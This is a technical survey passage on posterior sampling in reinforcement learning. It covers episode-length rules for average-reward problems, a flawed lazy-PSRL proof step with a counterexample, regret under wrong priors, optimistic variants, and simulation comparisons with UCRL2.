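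The starting state still affects the total reward by a bounded amount. Let $b_M(s)$ be the advantage, in total reward, of starting in $s$ instead of a fixed reference state. It satisfies an average-reward version of the Bellman recursion:

$$V^*(M) + b_M(s) = \max_a\Big\{\bar r_M(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P_M(s'\mid s,a)\,b_M(s')\Big\}.$$

The span of $M$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $b_M$. It is at most the diameter $D$. We assume that every model under the prior has a span of at most $B$, and $B$ now plays the role of $H$.

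### Choosing when to draw again

An agent could impose artificial episodes of a fixed length, as Osband and Van Roy suggest where a natural period exists, such as a day for a power plant. In general, this does not give sublinear regret. If the episodes are too short, the agent may never learn the optimal policy. Each change of policy can also add up to about $B$ to the regret, because the agent may be in a state that the new policy would have avoided. With a fixed episode length, the total added this way grows in proportion to $T$.

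Episodes therefore have to get longer. The optimistic algorithm UCRL2 starts a new one when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. With 10 states and 5 actions, this happens fewer than 800 times in a million steps, compared with 50,000 times if every episode lasts 20 steps. But the length of an episode then depends on the agent's actions and the true process's transitions. Suppose ten states each have one action and 100 past visits. If the agent stays in one state, the episode ends after 100 steps, but if it cycles through all ten, the episode lasts almost 1,000.

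Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari (2014), in *Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems*, applied the same idea to posterior sampling. To avoid the heavy computation of planning at every step, their method, lazy PSRL, keeps its policy until the uncertainty about the model has fallen substantially, as measured by the determinant of a matrix that grows with the data. In a finite MDP the determinant is essentially the product of the visit counts, including the prior's imaginary visits, and the agent draws a new model when the determinant has doubled. If ten state-action pairs have 100 visits each, doubling it takes about 100 more visits to a single pair, or about 72 spread evenly over all ten. The paper stated a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms and planning errors, even for some problems with infinitely many states.

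### The step that fails

Let $L_k$ be the length of episode $k$. Adding and subtracting $V^*(M_k)$ at every step, as in the episodic proof, splits the regret of the episode into two parts:

$$L_k\big[V^*(M^*)-V^*(M_k)\big] \;+\; \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{episode }k}\big[V^*(M_k)-r_t\big].$$

Posterior matching gives $\mathbb{E}[V^*(M^*)-V^*(M_k)\mid F_k]=0$. If the history fixes $L_k$, then the first part also has mean zero. Otherwise its mean is a covariance:

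$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_k\,(V^*(M^*)-V^*(M_k))\mid F_k\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(L_k,\;V^*(M^*)-V^*(M_k)\mid F_k\big).$$

The length depends on $M^*$ through the observed outcomes and on $M_k$ through the policy, so this is generally not zero.

The proof for lazy PSRL worked step by step, which made the mistake hard to see. For each step $t$, it conditioned on the history at the start of the episode containing $t$ and replaced $V^*(M^*)$ with $V^*(M_k)$. But that history does not determine whether the episode will still be running at step $t$. Considering only episodes that last until $t$ selects them by their outcomes, and after that selection $M^*$ and $M_k$ need not have the same distribution.

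Optimistic algorithms do not have this problem, because their first part is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true model, whatever the length of the episode. For PSRL, the first part has mean zero only if the episode lengths are uncorrelated with the differences.

### A counterexample with one state

Osband and Van Roy showed the fault with a problem that has one state and one action. The reward is always 0 or always 1, with equal probability. Suppose an episode ends at the first reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps if none comes, and consider the first 1,000 steps. The true and drawn models are independent, so the four combinations are equally likely:

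| True reward | Drawn reward | Length of first episode | $V^*(M^*)-V^*(M_1)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | −1 | −1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The difference averages zero, as matching requires, but the product averages $\tfrac14-\tfrac{1000}{4}=-249.75$. After the first episode the agent knows the reward, so later episodes add nothing. The discrepancy grows with the step limit and would be about −2,500 with a limit of 10,000 steps.

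The 2016 note gives this sum with the opposite sign, as more than 249. That is the value under the mirrored rule, which ends an episode at the first reward of 0. The sign matters because the proof needs only an upper bound on regret. Under the rule in the table, the faulty step drops a negative term, so the sum of the remaining terms is too large but is still a valid upper bound. Under the mirrored rule, the step drops $+249.75$ and the remaining terms add up to $-249.75$, which cannot be an upper bound because regret is never negative here.

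The agent has only one action, so it always earns the optimal reward and its true regret is zero under both rules. The example therefore refutes a step of the proof but leaves open whether lazy PSRL has low regret. It also does not use lazy PSRL's own rule. With a single state-action pair, the visit count doubles at times known in advance, so under that rule the history would determine each episode's length and the cancellation would hold.

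Osband and Van Roy proposed treating the lazy PSRL theorem as a conjecture. Theocharous, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also acknowledge the gap in the analysis. The repairs below prove bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for other episode-length rules, so the original claim remains a conjecture.

### Limiting the length in advance

Ouyang and colleagues changed the rule so that a length known at the start of the episode can replace the true length. Their algorithm, Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes (TSDE), ends an episode as soon as a visit count has doubled or the episode is one step longer than the previous one. So $L_k\le L_{k-1}+1$, and the agent knows $L_{k-1}$ before it draws $M_k$.

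The proof works with costs. Let $J(M)=1-V^*(M)$ be the smallest long-run average cost, where the cost of a step is 1 minus its reward. Since $J$ is never negative,

$$L_k\big[V^*(M^*)-V^*(M_k)\big] = L_kJ(M_k)-L_kJ(M^*) \le (L_{k-1}+1)\,J(M_k)-L_kJ(M^*).$$

Each episode starts at a stopping time, so posterior matching lets us replace $J(M_k)$ with $J(M^*)$ on average, which leaves $(L_{k-1}+1-L_k)\,J(M^*)$. When we sum over episodes, the lengths cancel in pairs, and with the convention $L_0=1$ the total is at most the number of episodes. The argument requires costs rather than rewards because the new rule limits episode lengths only from above, and a proof with rewards would need a lower limit on $L_k$.

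In the one-state example, the new limit allows at most two steps in the first episode. The discrepancy shrinks from −249.75 to $\tfrac14-\tfrac24=-0.25$.

The number of episodes must therefore be small. If no visit count ever doubled, the lengths would be 2, 3, 4 and so on, and a million steps would contain about 1,400 episodes. Doublings interrupt this growth only on the order of $SA\log T$ times. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that there are at most $\sqrt{2SAT\log T}$ episodes.

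The rest of the regret comes from two sources. Each change of policy costs at most $B$, and errors in the drawn transition probabilities add up much as in the 2013 proof. The doubling rule matters for these errors, because it stops the agent from relying for long on counts that are out of date. The result is

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(T)\le (B+1)\sqrt{2SAT\log T}+49\,BS\sqrt{AT\log(AT)}.$$

The agent does not need to know $B$ or $T$. As in the episodic case, the guarantee is of little use for short runs. With 10 states, 5 actions and $B=20$, the bound exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about $1.2\times10^{10}$ steps.

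Planning need not be exact either. The rate stays the same if the policy for episode $k$ is within $1/(k+1)$ of optimal in the drawn model, as measured by the Bellman equation. The tolerance has to shrink because later episodes can be longer. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the two stopping rules to problems with cost constraints and proves the same rate for each cost.

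### Drawing at random times

The covariance also vanishes if the length is independent of the models. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy have the agent draw a new model at each step with probability $p$, using a coin flip that is independent of everything else. The mean length is then $1/p$ in all four rows of the one-state table, and the positive and negative products cancel.

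Under this rule, a reward $h$ steps ahead falls within the current episode with probability $(1-p)^h$, so the agent plans by maximising discounted reward with discount factor $1-p$. The discount applies only to planning, and regret still compares the agent's total reward with the best long-run average.

The choice of $p$ balances two sources of regret. Let $\tau$ be a bound on the reward averaging time, which limits how far a policy's expected total reward can differ from its long-run average times the number of steps. For an optimal policy, the reward averaging time is equivalent to the span. The agent draws a new model about $pT$ times, and each draw adds regret of order $\tau$, for a total of order $\tau pT$. Long episodes add a term of order $SA/p$, because the agent can spend a whole episode acting on poor information about a state-action pair it has rarely tried. With $p=\sqrt{SA/T}$,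 both terms are of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring factors of $\tau$, and the total regret is of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithms. For 10 states, 5 actions and a million steps, the agent then draws a new model about every 140 steps.

If $p$ stayed fixed, the regret per step would not tend to zero, so an agent that does not know $T$ can divide time into blocks that double in length and lower $p$ with each new block.

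### Schedules fixed before the run

A simpler repair is to fix every length in advance, so that $L_k$ is a constant and matching applies directly. But the schedule affects how quickly the agent learns.

Theocharous and colleagues make each episode twice as long as the last, so the agent solves only about 20 planning problems in a million steps. They prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ under two main conditions. The model must depend smoothly on a single unknown number, and the posterior must concentrate at a certain rate. The concentration condition can fail in a very simple problem, although they describe it as ruling out degenerate ones.

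In the example with two models, suppose the agent returns to the start state after every second step, without resets. Suppose also that model 1, in which left is better, has prior probability 0.1 and is true. Until the agent draws model 1, it goes right, learns nothing and loses 0.2 per step. The chance that it has not drawn model 1 in its first $j$ draws is $0.9^j$, and episode $j$ lasts $2^{j-1}$ steps. The expected loss from each episode is therefore 1.8 times that from the previous one, while the length of the run roughly doubles, so regret grows at least like $T^{0.85}$. After a million steps, the case where model 1 is true contributes about 2,750 to the Bayesian regret. If episode $k$ lasted $k$ steps instead, it would contribute less than 2, however long the run.

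Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Posterior Sampling*, analysed this slower schedule, which is TSDE without the use of visit counts to decide when to resample. Their bound depends on the schedule only through the number of episodes and the length of the longest one. With $L_k=k$, both are of order $\sqrt T$, so the regret bound is of order $BSA\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, a factor of $\sqrt A$ worse than the TSDE bound.

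Their regret bound is also smaller when the prior is good. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the agent's first drawn policy is not the optimal one. If the agent knows an upper bound $\hat\varepsilon$ on $\varepsilon$, it can make episode $k$ last $\hat\varepsilon k$ steps, rounded up, and its regret is then at most $3B$ plus a term of order $BSA\sqrt{\hat\varepsilon T}$. Drawing more often adds little regret in this case because most new draws give the same policy. Tang and colleagues apply this to an agent that first sees demonstrations by a nearly optimal expert. Under further conditions, including a minimum gap between the best action and the others, $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially with the number of demonstrated steps.

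### Rates so far

The table lists the rates up to logarithms.

| Source | When the agent draws a new model | Bayesian regret | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari | When a determinant doubles | $\sqrt T$, conjectured | Smooth parameters, concentrating posterior |
| Ouyang and colleagues | When a visit count doubles or the episode is one step longer than the last | $BS\sqrt{AT}$ | Weakly communicating, span at most $B$ |
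| *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* | With probability $\sqrt{SA/T}$ at each step | $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$ | Weakly communicating, averaging time at most $\tau$ |
| Theocharous and colleagues | After 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | $\sqrt T$ | One smooth parameter, concentrating posterior |
| Tang and colleagues | After 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | $BSA\sqrt T$ | Communicating, span at most $B$ |

Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, study a different criterion, the discounted reward that the agent can expect to lose from the current time onward. They show that its expected value falls to zero exponentially fast when the unknown parameter has finitely many possible values. One of their conditions requires every state to be accessible from every other, which excludes heaven-and-hell problems.

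For average reward, Jaksch and colleagues proved a worst-case lower bound of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. When the span is close to the diameter, the TSDE bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$. Agrawal and Jia claimed the rate $D\sqrt{SAT}$ for their optimistic variant, but according to *Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits*, they acknowledge an error in the proof in the latest version of their paper. Tang and colleagues still use the rate as a benchmark. The minimax theorem of Goo and Hong does not close the gap between the upper and lower bounds either, because it requires every episode to last exactly $H$ steps.

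## Wrong priors and guarantees for one fixed decision process

Every bound so far assumes that $M^*$ is drawn from the agent's prior. But that prior is often a guess, and sometimes $M^*$ is a fixed decision process that was not drawn at random.

Suppose model 1 is true in 90% of runs of the two-model example, but the agent's prior gives it a probability of 0.1. In the first episode, the agent goes right nine times out of ten, which loses 0.4 whenever model 1 is true. Its expected regret is $0.9\times0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.1\times0.3=0.327$. The model gap is positive only when the agent goes left in model 2, so it averages $0.1\times0.1\times0.7=0.007$. A proof that bounds only the model gap therefore leaves out almost all of the regret.

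The missing 0.32 is the difference between the mean optimal values of the true model, 0.86, and the drawn model, 0.54. This difference equals $0.4\times(0.9-0.1)$ here and is zero under a correct prior.

If we swap the two numbers, so that the agent's prior is 0.9 and model 1 is true in 10% of runs, the regret is 0.247 and the model gap is 0.567. The gap now overstates the regret by 0.32, so a bound on the gap still bounds the regret. The agent also goes left most of the time and quickly learns that its prior was wrong. The pessimistic prior does more harm because it makes the model gap understate the regret and keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct it.

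### The price of drawing from the wrong distribution

Let $\mu_k$ be the true posterior, which Bayes' rule gives when we start from the prior that really generates $M^*$. Let $\nu_k$ be the distribution from which the agent draws $M_k$. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(\mu_k,\nu_k)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of models. As with an inexact sampler, the mean optimal values differ by at most $H$ times this distance, so

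$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k\mid F_k]\le\mathbb{E}[D_k\mid F_k]+H\,\mathrm{TV}(\mu_k,\nu_k).$$

In the example, the distance is 0.8. Multiplying it by $H=2$ gives a penalty of 1.6, but the optimal values span only 0.4, and using that range instead gives exactly 0.32.

This extra term appears a second time in the concentration proofs, because the drawn model may now lie outside the confidence set more often than the true one. Over the whole run, the regret bound grows by at most $2H$ times the sum of the distances.

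For a wrong prior, that sum depends on whether the agent collects the data that correct it. Each observation multiplies the true odds and the agent's odds on model 1 by the same factor, so the true odds always stay 81 times as high. The probabilities still converge, because both approach 1 or both approach 0:

| Results of going left | True probability of model 1 | Agent's probability | Distance | Difference in mean optimal value |
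|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.320 |
| G | 0.976 | 0.333 | 0.643 | 0.257 |
| G, G | 0.995 | 0.692 | 0.302 | 0.121 |
| G, G, G | 0.999 | 0.910 | 0.089 | 0.035 |

Three good results nearly remove the error. But the agent first has to go left, which takes ten episodes on average, and until then the distance stays at 0.8.

If the agent has the right prior but samples only approximately, $\nu_k$ is the sampler's distribution, which need not get closer to the posterior as data accumulate. The sampler's error must fall roughly like $1/\sqrt k$ to keep the total penalty of order $H\sqrt K$, so the agent has to use more computation for later draws.

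The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Suppose model 2 is true and a sampler keeps the probability of each model at or above 1%. The agent then keeps going left in one episode out of a hundred, for an average regret of 0.003 per episode. If a sampler instead rounds probabilities below 0.2 down to zero, an even prior and a first result of B give model 1 a posterior probability of 1/9, so the agent never goes left again. Its expected regret is 0.044 in every later episode, the same as the greedy agent's.

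*Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025) has a similar additive term for bandits, of up to $2BT$ times the total variation distance between a true and an approximate distribution, where $B$ is the scale of the rewards. A bound with this term is useful only if the approximation improves as the run length $T$ grows.

### When no model under the prior is true

In the cases above, the agent's prior includes the true model. Now suppose that left really leads to G with probability 0.55, while the agent still considers only 0.9 and 0.2. Going left is the better choice. But a hundred tries typically give 55 Gs and 45 Bs. Each G multiplies the odds on model 1 by 4.5 and each B divides them by 8, so together they divide the odds by about 50,000. The agent becomes increasingly confident in model 2, goes right, and loses 0.05 in almost every episode, no matter how long it runs. The same thing happens whenever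 the true probability lies between 0.5 and about 0.58.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behaviour of Thompson sampling with two actions and a misspecified model. In the self-confirming case, the agent's belief can settle at either extreme, at random. In the self-defeating case, it never settles. Regret per round goes to zero only when the evidence leads the agent towards the action with the higher true reward.

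*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) studies agents that use a learned sequence model to fill in outcomes they have not observed. Its per-round regret bound includes a penalty for errors in that model, and the penalty does not shrink as the run gets longer. According to the same paper, earlier work on bandits shows that such a penalty cannot be avoided in general. Standard worst-case bounds for Thompson sampling have no such term because they assume diffuse priors, which make the agent try every action often enough.

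### Carrying a Bayesian bound over to other models

If the agent's prior does give the true model some weight, its Bayesian regret bound still has some force. Let $\tilde\mu$ be the agent's prior, $\mu$ the true distribution of $M^*$, and $R_K(m)$ the expected total regret of this agent when model $m$ is true. How often $m$ occurs has no effect on $R_K(m)$. Regret is never negative, so

$$\sum_m\mu(m)R_K(m)=\sum_m\frac{\mu(m)}{\tilde\mu(m)}\,\tilde\mu(m)R_K(m)\le\max_m\frac{\mu(m)}{\tilde\mu(m)}\;\sum_m\tilde\mu(m)R_K(m).$$

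Russo and Van Roy state this bound for general distributions, with a density ratio in place of $\mu(m)/\tilde\mu(m)$. The last sum is the Bayesian regret the agent would have if its prior were correct, so all the earlier theorems apply to it.

In the example, the largest ratio is $0.9/0.1=9$. If the agent's prior were correct, its regret in the first episode would be $0.7\times0.1\times0.9=0.063$. The bound is therefore $9\times0.063=0.567$, while the actual regret is 0.327.

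This bound is loose for one episode but much better over long runs, because it multiplies the regret by a constant instead of adding a penalty in every episode. For an agent with a prior of 0.1, the entropy bound is about 12 after 1,000 episodes, so the true average regret is at most about 106. If the prior gives a possible model zero probability, as in the example with a true probability of 0.55, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no information.

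An agent can therefore guard against a wrong prior by spreading its prior out. With an even prior on the two models, the ratio is at most 2 whichever is true. More generally, if the agent averages $N$ candidate priors, the ratio to each candidate is at most $N$. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) mentions mixture priors as one proposed fix for misspecification, along with a bandit algorithm that learns the right prior through interaction.

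If $\mu$ is the agent's own prior restricted to a family of MDPs with prior probability $q$, the ratio is $1/q$. So, as for a single model, the average regret within the family is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $q$. Osband and colleagues use this to extend their result on $T^\alpha$ growth to runs in which $M^*$ belongs to any family with positive prior probability. They conclude that the guarantee holds as long as the true MDP is not impossible under the prior.

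With a continuous prior, each single MDP has probability zero, so this conclusion weakens to a statement about a neighbourhood of the true MDP, and neighbourhoods in high dimensions have very little probability. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 450 free transition probabilities. If each had an independent 1-in-50 chance of being close to its true value, $1/q$ would have 765 digits. The result also bounds only the average regret over the neighbourhood, so regret could still be high at some point inside it. Liu and Li note that with uncountably many models and no assumption linking neighbouring ones, the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling is linear for most true models.

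If $B$ bounds the Bayesian regret, Markov's inequality implies that the total regret of a single run exceeds $B/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. This probability includes the draw of $M^*$, so the runs that exceed the threshold may all come from the same few models. Within a family of models with prior probability $q$, the bound on the probability of exceeding $B/\delta$ rises to $\delta/q$. If $q=0.01$, guaranteeing a probability of at most 5% therefore requires $\delta=0.0005$, which gives a regret threshold of $2{,}000B$.

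### How much a bad prior can cost

For a single model with prior probability $p$, the density ratio is $1/p$. Liu and Li found the exact worst-case dependence on $p$ for bandits with two actions and two models. The worst-case regret of Thompson sampling is of order $\sqrt{K/p}$ when the true model's prior probability $p$ is small, and of order $\sqrt{(1-p)K}$ when $p$ is close to 1. Their upper bounds require that no single observation changes the odds between the two models by more than a constant factor.

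Their hard case for a small $p$ has the same form as the two-model example. Right has mean reward 1/2, and left has mean reward $1/2+\Delta$ in model 1 and $1/2-\Delta$ in model 2, with $\Delta=1/\sqrt{8pK}$. With $p=1/100$ and $K=10{,}000$, $\Delta$ is about 0.035. At first the agent goes left about once in a hundred episodes, which would give about 100 tries over the run. The average reward from 100 tries has a standard error of 0.05, and the mean reward for left differs by only 0.07 between the models. The agent therefore stays unsure for much of the run and keeps going right. When model 1 is true, this loses 0.035 per episode, or up to about 350 over the run.

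Ignoring constants, $\sqrt{K/p}$ is 1,000, and the corresponding rate for an agent that starts with $p=0.99$ is 10. Dividing a prior-free bound of order $\sqrt K$ by $p$ gives 10,000, while dividing the entropy bound by $p$ gives about 2,100. So dividing a Bayesian bound by prior mass loses little if the bound already accounts for the prior, but a lot otherwise.

Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little. They also show that EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that starts with the prior probabilities as weights, has the same worst-case dependence on $p$ up to logarithmic factors, so this dependence is not unique to Thompson sampling.

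*Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports much less sensitivity to the prior. In its simulations, changing the mean or spread of a Gaussian prior hardly affected regret, and regret had the same long-run growth under misspecified priors as under the correct one. The two findings are compatible because Liu and Li chose their models to be as hard to tell apart as the prior allows, whereas a Gaussian prior gives some weight to every parameter value, so the algorithm can easily correct a moderate error in the mean from data.

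### Putting optimism back

A worst-case proof has to hold for one fixed $M^*$. Given the history, $M^*$ is then a constant and only $M_k$ is random, so posterior matching no longer applies. If model 1 is true and the agent's probability for it is $p$, the true optimal value exceeds the expected optimal value of the drawn model by $0.4(1-p)$. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025) call this shortfall the optimism error in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, and a worst-case proof must show that it stays small.

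The usual remedy is to change the algorithm so that it overestimates values more often. For example, the agent can draw several models and act on the one with the highest optimal value. After an even prior and a first B, model 1 has posterior probability 1/9, so the agent draws it at least once 11% of the time with one draw, 69% with ten and 99% with forty. If model 2 is true, using ten draws instead of one increases the agent's expected regret in that episode from 0.033 to 0.21.

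Agrawal and Jia (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to average-reward problems without resets, where the true MDP has an unknown finite diameter $D$. Their agent draws new transition rows whenever some visit count has doubled. For each state-action pair with enough visits, it widens the posterior by dividing the counts by a number of order $\log T$, then draws on the order of $S$ rows from it, up to logarithmic factors. It then plans as if it could choose which of the drawn rows applies. For pairs with fewer visits, it lowers every observed frequency by a margin and gives the freed probability to one randomly chosen next state.

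The proof needs the draws to be optimistic only about the true MDP's value function, which is unknown but fixed. For each state-action pair, a single draw gives an average next-step value at least about as high as the true one with probability of order $1/S$, so the agent needs about $S$ draws. In the model the agent plans with, a policy that copies the true optimal policy and always picks the favourable rows then has an average reward close to or above the true optimum, and the agent's own policy does at least as well.

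The rest of the proof bounds errors for value functions that depend on the data, which adds a factor of $\sqrt S$. The resulting regret bound holds with high probability and is of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms, the same rate as UCRL2. This corrects the faulty rate in Agrawal and Jia's 2017 paper, *Optimistic posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*. Zhang and Ji traced the mistake to a step that conditions on the size of the largest error over all value vectors as if it were the error for one vector chosen in advance.

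The constants make the analysed algorithm very different from PSRL. With 10 states, a million steps and a failure probability of 0.0005, the agent starts to draw a state-action pair's rows from the posterior only after about 1.9 billion visits to that pair, so it would never do so in such a run. Agrawal and Jia did not try to optimise the constants, and they write that it is unclear whether the extra draws are only an artifact of the analysis.

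*Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) showed that a logarithmic number of draws is enough to reach the best possible regret rate for episodes of fixed length. For stage-dependent models with known rewards, regret is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ with high probability, up to logarithms and a lower-order term.

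OPSRL also widens the posterior. At every step of the backward recursion, it draws several transition rows for each state and action and uses the one with the highest value. Its prior puts all its weight on an imaginary state that gives more than any real reward at every step until the episode ends, so untried actions start with high estimated values. A sharper bound on Dirichlet tails shows that each draw is high enough with probability at least 0.079, whatever the number of states. With 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, a million episodes and a failure probability of 0.05, about 300 draws per row are enough, and doubling the number of states adds only eight or nine.

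Agrawal and colleagues applied the idea to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without learning a model. Their agent keeps a Gaussian distribution for each value and draws from it. The two obvious ways of using these draws fail. If the agent takes one draw per step, and each draw is optimistic with probability 0.16 and depends on the next step's draw being optimistic too, the chance that all 20 steps are optimistic is about $10^{-16}$. If the agent instead takes the best of $J$ draws at every step, the errors can grow over $H$ steps by a factor of order $J^{H/2}$, which is about 1,000 for two draws and 20 steps.

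They solve this by choosing actions with single draws and using several draws only when updating the estimates, and then only for the action with the highest mean. This gives regret of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithms, while the lower bound is of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$. The version with one draw everywhere did better in their experiments, but they have no regret bound for it.

### Unmodified PSRL in a fixed MDP

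Goo and Hong point out that none of these guarantees covers PSRL itself, because PSRL uses one draw from the unwidened posterior. Liu and Li's lower bound also rules out a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt K$ that holds for every prior, since the regret in their small, hard MDP is at least $K/238$ when $p=1/K$. Any such bound must therefore be limited to particular priors, such as a uniform Dirichlet prior on each row.

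For a fixed average-reward MDP, Gopalan and Mannor (2015), cited in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration*, give a regret bound that grows like $\log T$ when the prior puts enough weight near the true model. The bound's constant depends on the MDP and can be large when models are hard to tell apart, so it is not a worst-case bound.

In 2022, Tiapkin and colleagues listed as an open question whether a high-probability regret bound holds for PSRL with a single draw and no widening. Goo and Hong's 2026 minimax theorem does not answer this question, because it bounds regret averaged over the prior. For the standard priors, a worst-case regret bound of order $\sqrt K$ for unmodified PSRL still appears to be open.

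## What simulations show

Simulations can show how much regret PSRL has in a problem of modest size and how it performs in a fixed MDP under a standard prior. The theorems give little information about either. A simulation measures Bayesian regret only if every run draws its true model from the agent's own prior. Most published experiments instead use the same true model in every run, so their average regret estimates the expected regret in that one model, which the Bayesian theorems barely constrain.

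### PSRL against UCRL2

Osband and colleagues ran both kinds of test in 2013. They sampled random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions from the agent's prior, and they also tested RiverSwim, a fixed chain of six states. In RiverSwim, the agent starts at the left end, where it can collect a small reward. Swimming left always works, but swimming right, against the current, often fails. The best policy is still to keep trying to swim right, because the reward at the far end is much larger.

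The table gives total regret over 10,000 steps, from 20 runs. With resets, an episode lasts 20 steps. Without resets, PSRL uses UCRL2's doubling rule to decide when to draw a new model.

| Problem | PSRL | UCRL2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, with resets | 10,400 | 59,200 | 5.7 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 | 15 |
| RiverSwim, with resets | 68.8 | 1,260 | 18 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34 |

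Only the simulations on random MDPs measure Bayesian regret, and they do not meet the conditions of the 2013 theorem. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but the simulations use a normal-gamma prior, under which mean rewards can take any value. In the first row, PSRL loses more than 1 per step, which would be impossible with rewards between 0 and 1. Posterior matching still holds, but the regret bound does not apply. UCRL2's confidence sets also assume rewards between 0 and 1, which may explain part of its higher regret. In the runs without resets, episode lengths depend on the data, which the theorem does not allow either.

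In the RiverSwim simulations, PSRL starts with a wrong prior, which treats every state as a possible successor of every other, although the swimmer can only move to a neighbouring state. The error does little harm because the prior on each row of transition probabilities has the weight of only one observation. After one real move, the agent already gives the observed next state an average probability of 58%.

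The regret bounds for PSRL and UCRL2 have the same order, so they do not predict the gap in measured regret between the two algorithms. For a problem of RiverSwim's size, the 2013 bound as printed is about 318,000, while PSRL's measured regret is 69. Algorithms that use tighter confidence sets, based on a different measure of distance, improve on UCRL2, but according to Osband and colleagues their regret on RiverSwim is still orders of magnitude higher than PSRL's.

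### Chains of growing length

Osband and Van Roy designed their 2017 experiment to test their conjecture about PSRL's regret rate by measuring how learning time grows with the size of the problem. The test problem is a chain of $N$ states with episodes of $N$ steps. The agent starts at one end and chooses left or right at each step. Going right every time is optimal, and every other policy has an expected reward of zero. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find the reward, or about $10^{15}$ for $N=50$.

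They ran chains from $N=2$ to $N=100$ with ten random seeds each, for up to ten million episodes. The learning time is the first $K$ at which the average regret per episode is at most 0.1. A regret bound translates directly into a prediction for it. With $S=H=N$, $A=2$ and $T=KN$, the conjectured rate $\sqrt{HSAT}$ equals $\sqrt{2N^3K}$. Dividing by $K$ gives an average of $\sqrt{2N^3/K}$, which falls to 0.1 when $K=200N^3$. The same calculation for the other two algorithms gives:

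| Algorithm | Regret rate | Learning time grows like | Effect of doubling $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | $N^5$ | 32 times as long |
| Gaussian PSRL | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | $N^4$ | 16 times as long |
| PSRL | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $N^3$ | 8 times as long |

On a log-log plot, the predicted slopes are therefore 5, 4 and 3, and Osband and Van Roy report that the measured slopes match them almost exactly. This was good evidence for the conjecture at the time, but it has two weaknesses. Since $S$ and $H$ are always equal, a slope of 3 fits a learning time of order $HS^2$ as well as the conjectured $H^2S$. The chains are also not drawn from the agent's prior. Osband and Van Roy chose them to be as hard as possible and say they are "decidedly *not*" typical of it. Under a uniform Dirichlet prior, each action leads to every state with average probability $1/N$, so a typical draw has no long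 corridor.

PSRL's success on the chains is therefore further evidence about how it performs with a wrong prior. Every run of PSRL and Gaussian PSRL at every length learned the optimal policy. Osband and Van Roy took this as a sign that a worst-case bound might hold for PSRL with a suitable diffuse prior. But ten successes at one length are weak evidence against rare failures. If PSRL failed in a quarter of runs, it would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

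With its constant set to 1 and its logarithms dropped, the formula for PSRL predicts $2\times10^8$ episodes at $N=100$, at least twenty times as many as PSRL needed in the experiment.

Osband and Van Roy varied the algorithms in several ways:

- Shrinking the confidence sets of the optimistic algorithms by factors of up to 100 sometimes lowered their regret but did not change how it scaled, and with the smallest sets some runs never converged.
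- On a chain of length 10, PSRL was insensitive to the strength of its prior over several orders of magnitude. It had trouble only when it treated each observed reward as far more precise than it was.
- Drawing several models per episode and acting on the most favourable values gave almost the same regret as PSRL, at a higher computational cost.

One comparison shows the danger of relying on a single family of problems. BOLT, an algorithm that adds optimistic imaginary data, scaled nearly as well as PSRL on the chains. In a noisier problem with many possible next states, its uncertainty sometimes shrank too quickly, and its regret then grew in proportion to the number of episodes.

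### Stronger optimistic algorithms

UCRL2 is a weak baseline by current standards. Tiapkin and colleagues compared PSRL with the minimax-optimal UCBVI in a grid of 100 states. Episodes last 50 steps, moves go wrong with probability 0.2, and only the far corner gives a reward. PSRL and their optimistic variant, OPSRL, had similar regret over four seeds. OPSRL had lower regret than both UCBVI and randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which adds Gaussian noise to the rewards before planning.

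The OPSRL in this experiment is quite different from the one in the theorem. For a grid of this size, 10,000 episodes and a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem requires the agent to divide its counts by about 103 and start each row with roughly 15,000 or more imaginary moves to an optimistic state. The tested version does not divide the counts and starts each row with one imaginary move. The experiment also simplifies UCBVI's bonuses, because the theoretical ones often perform poorly.

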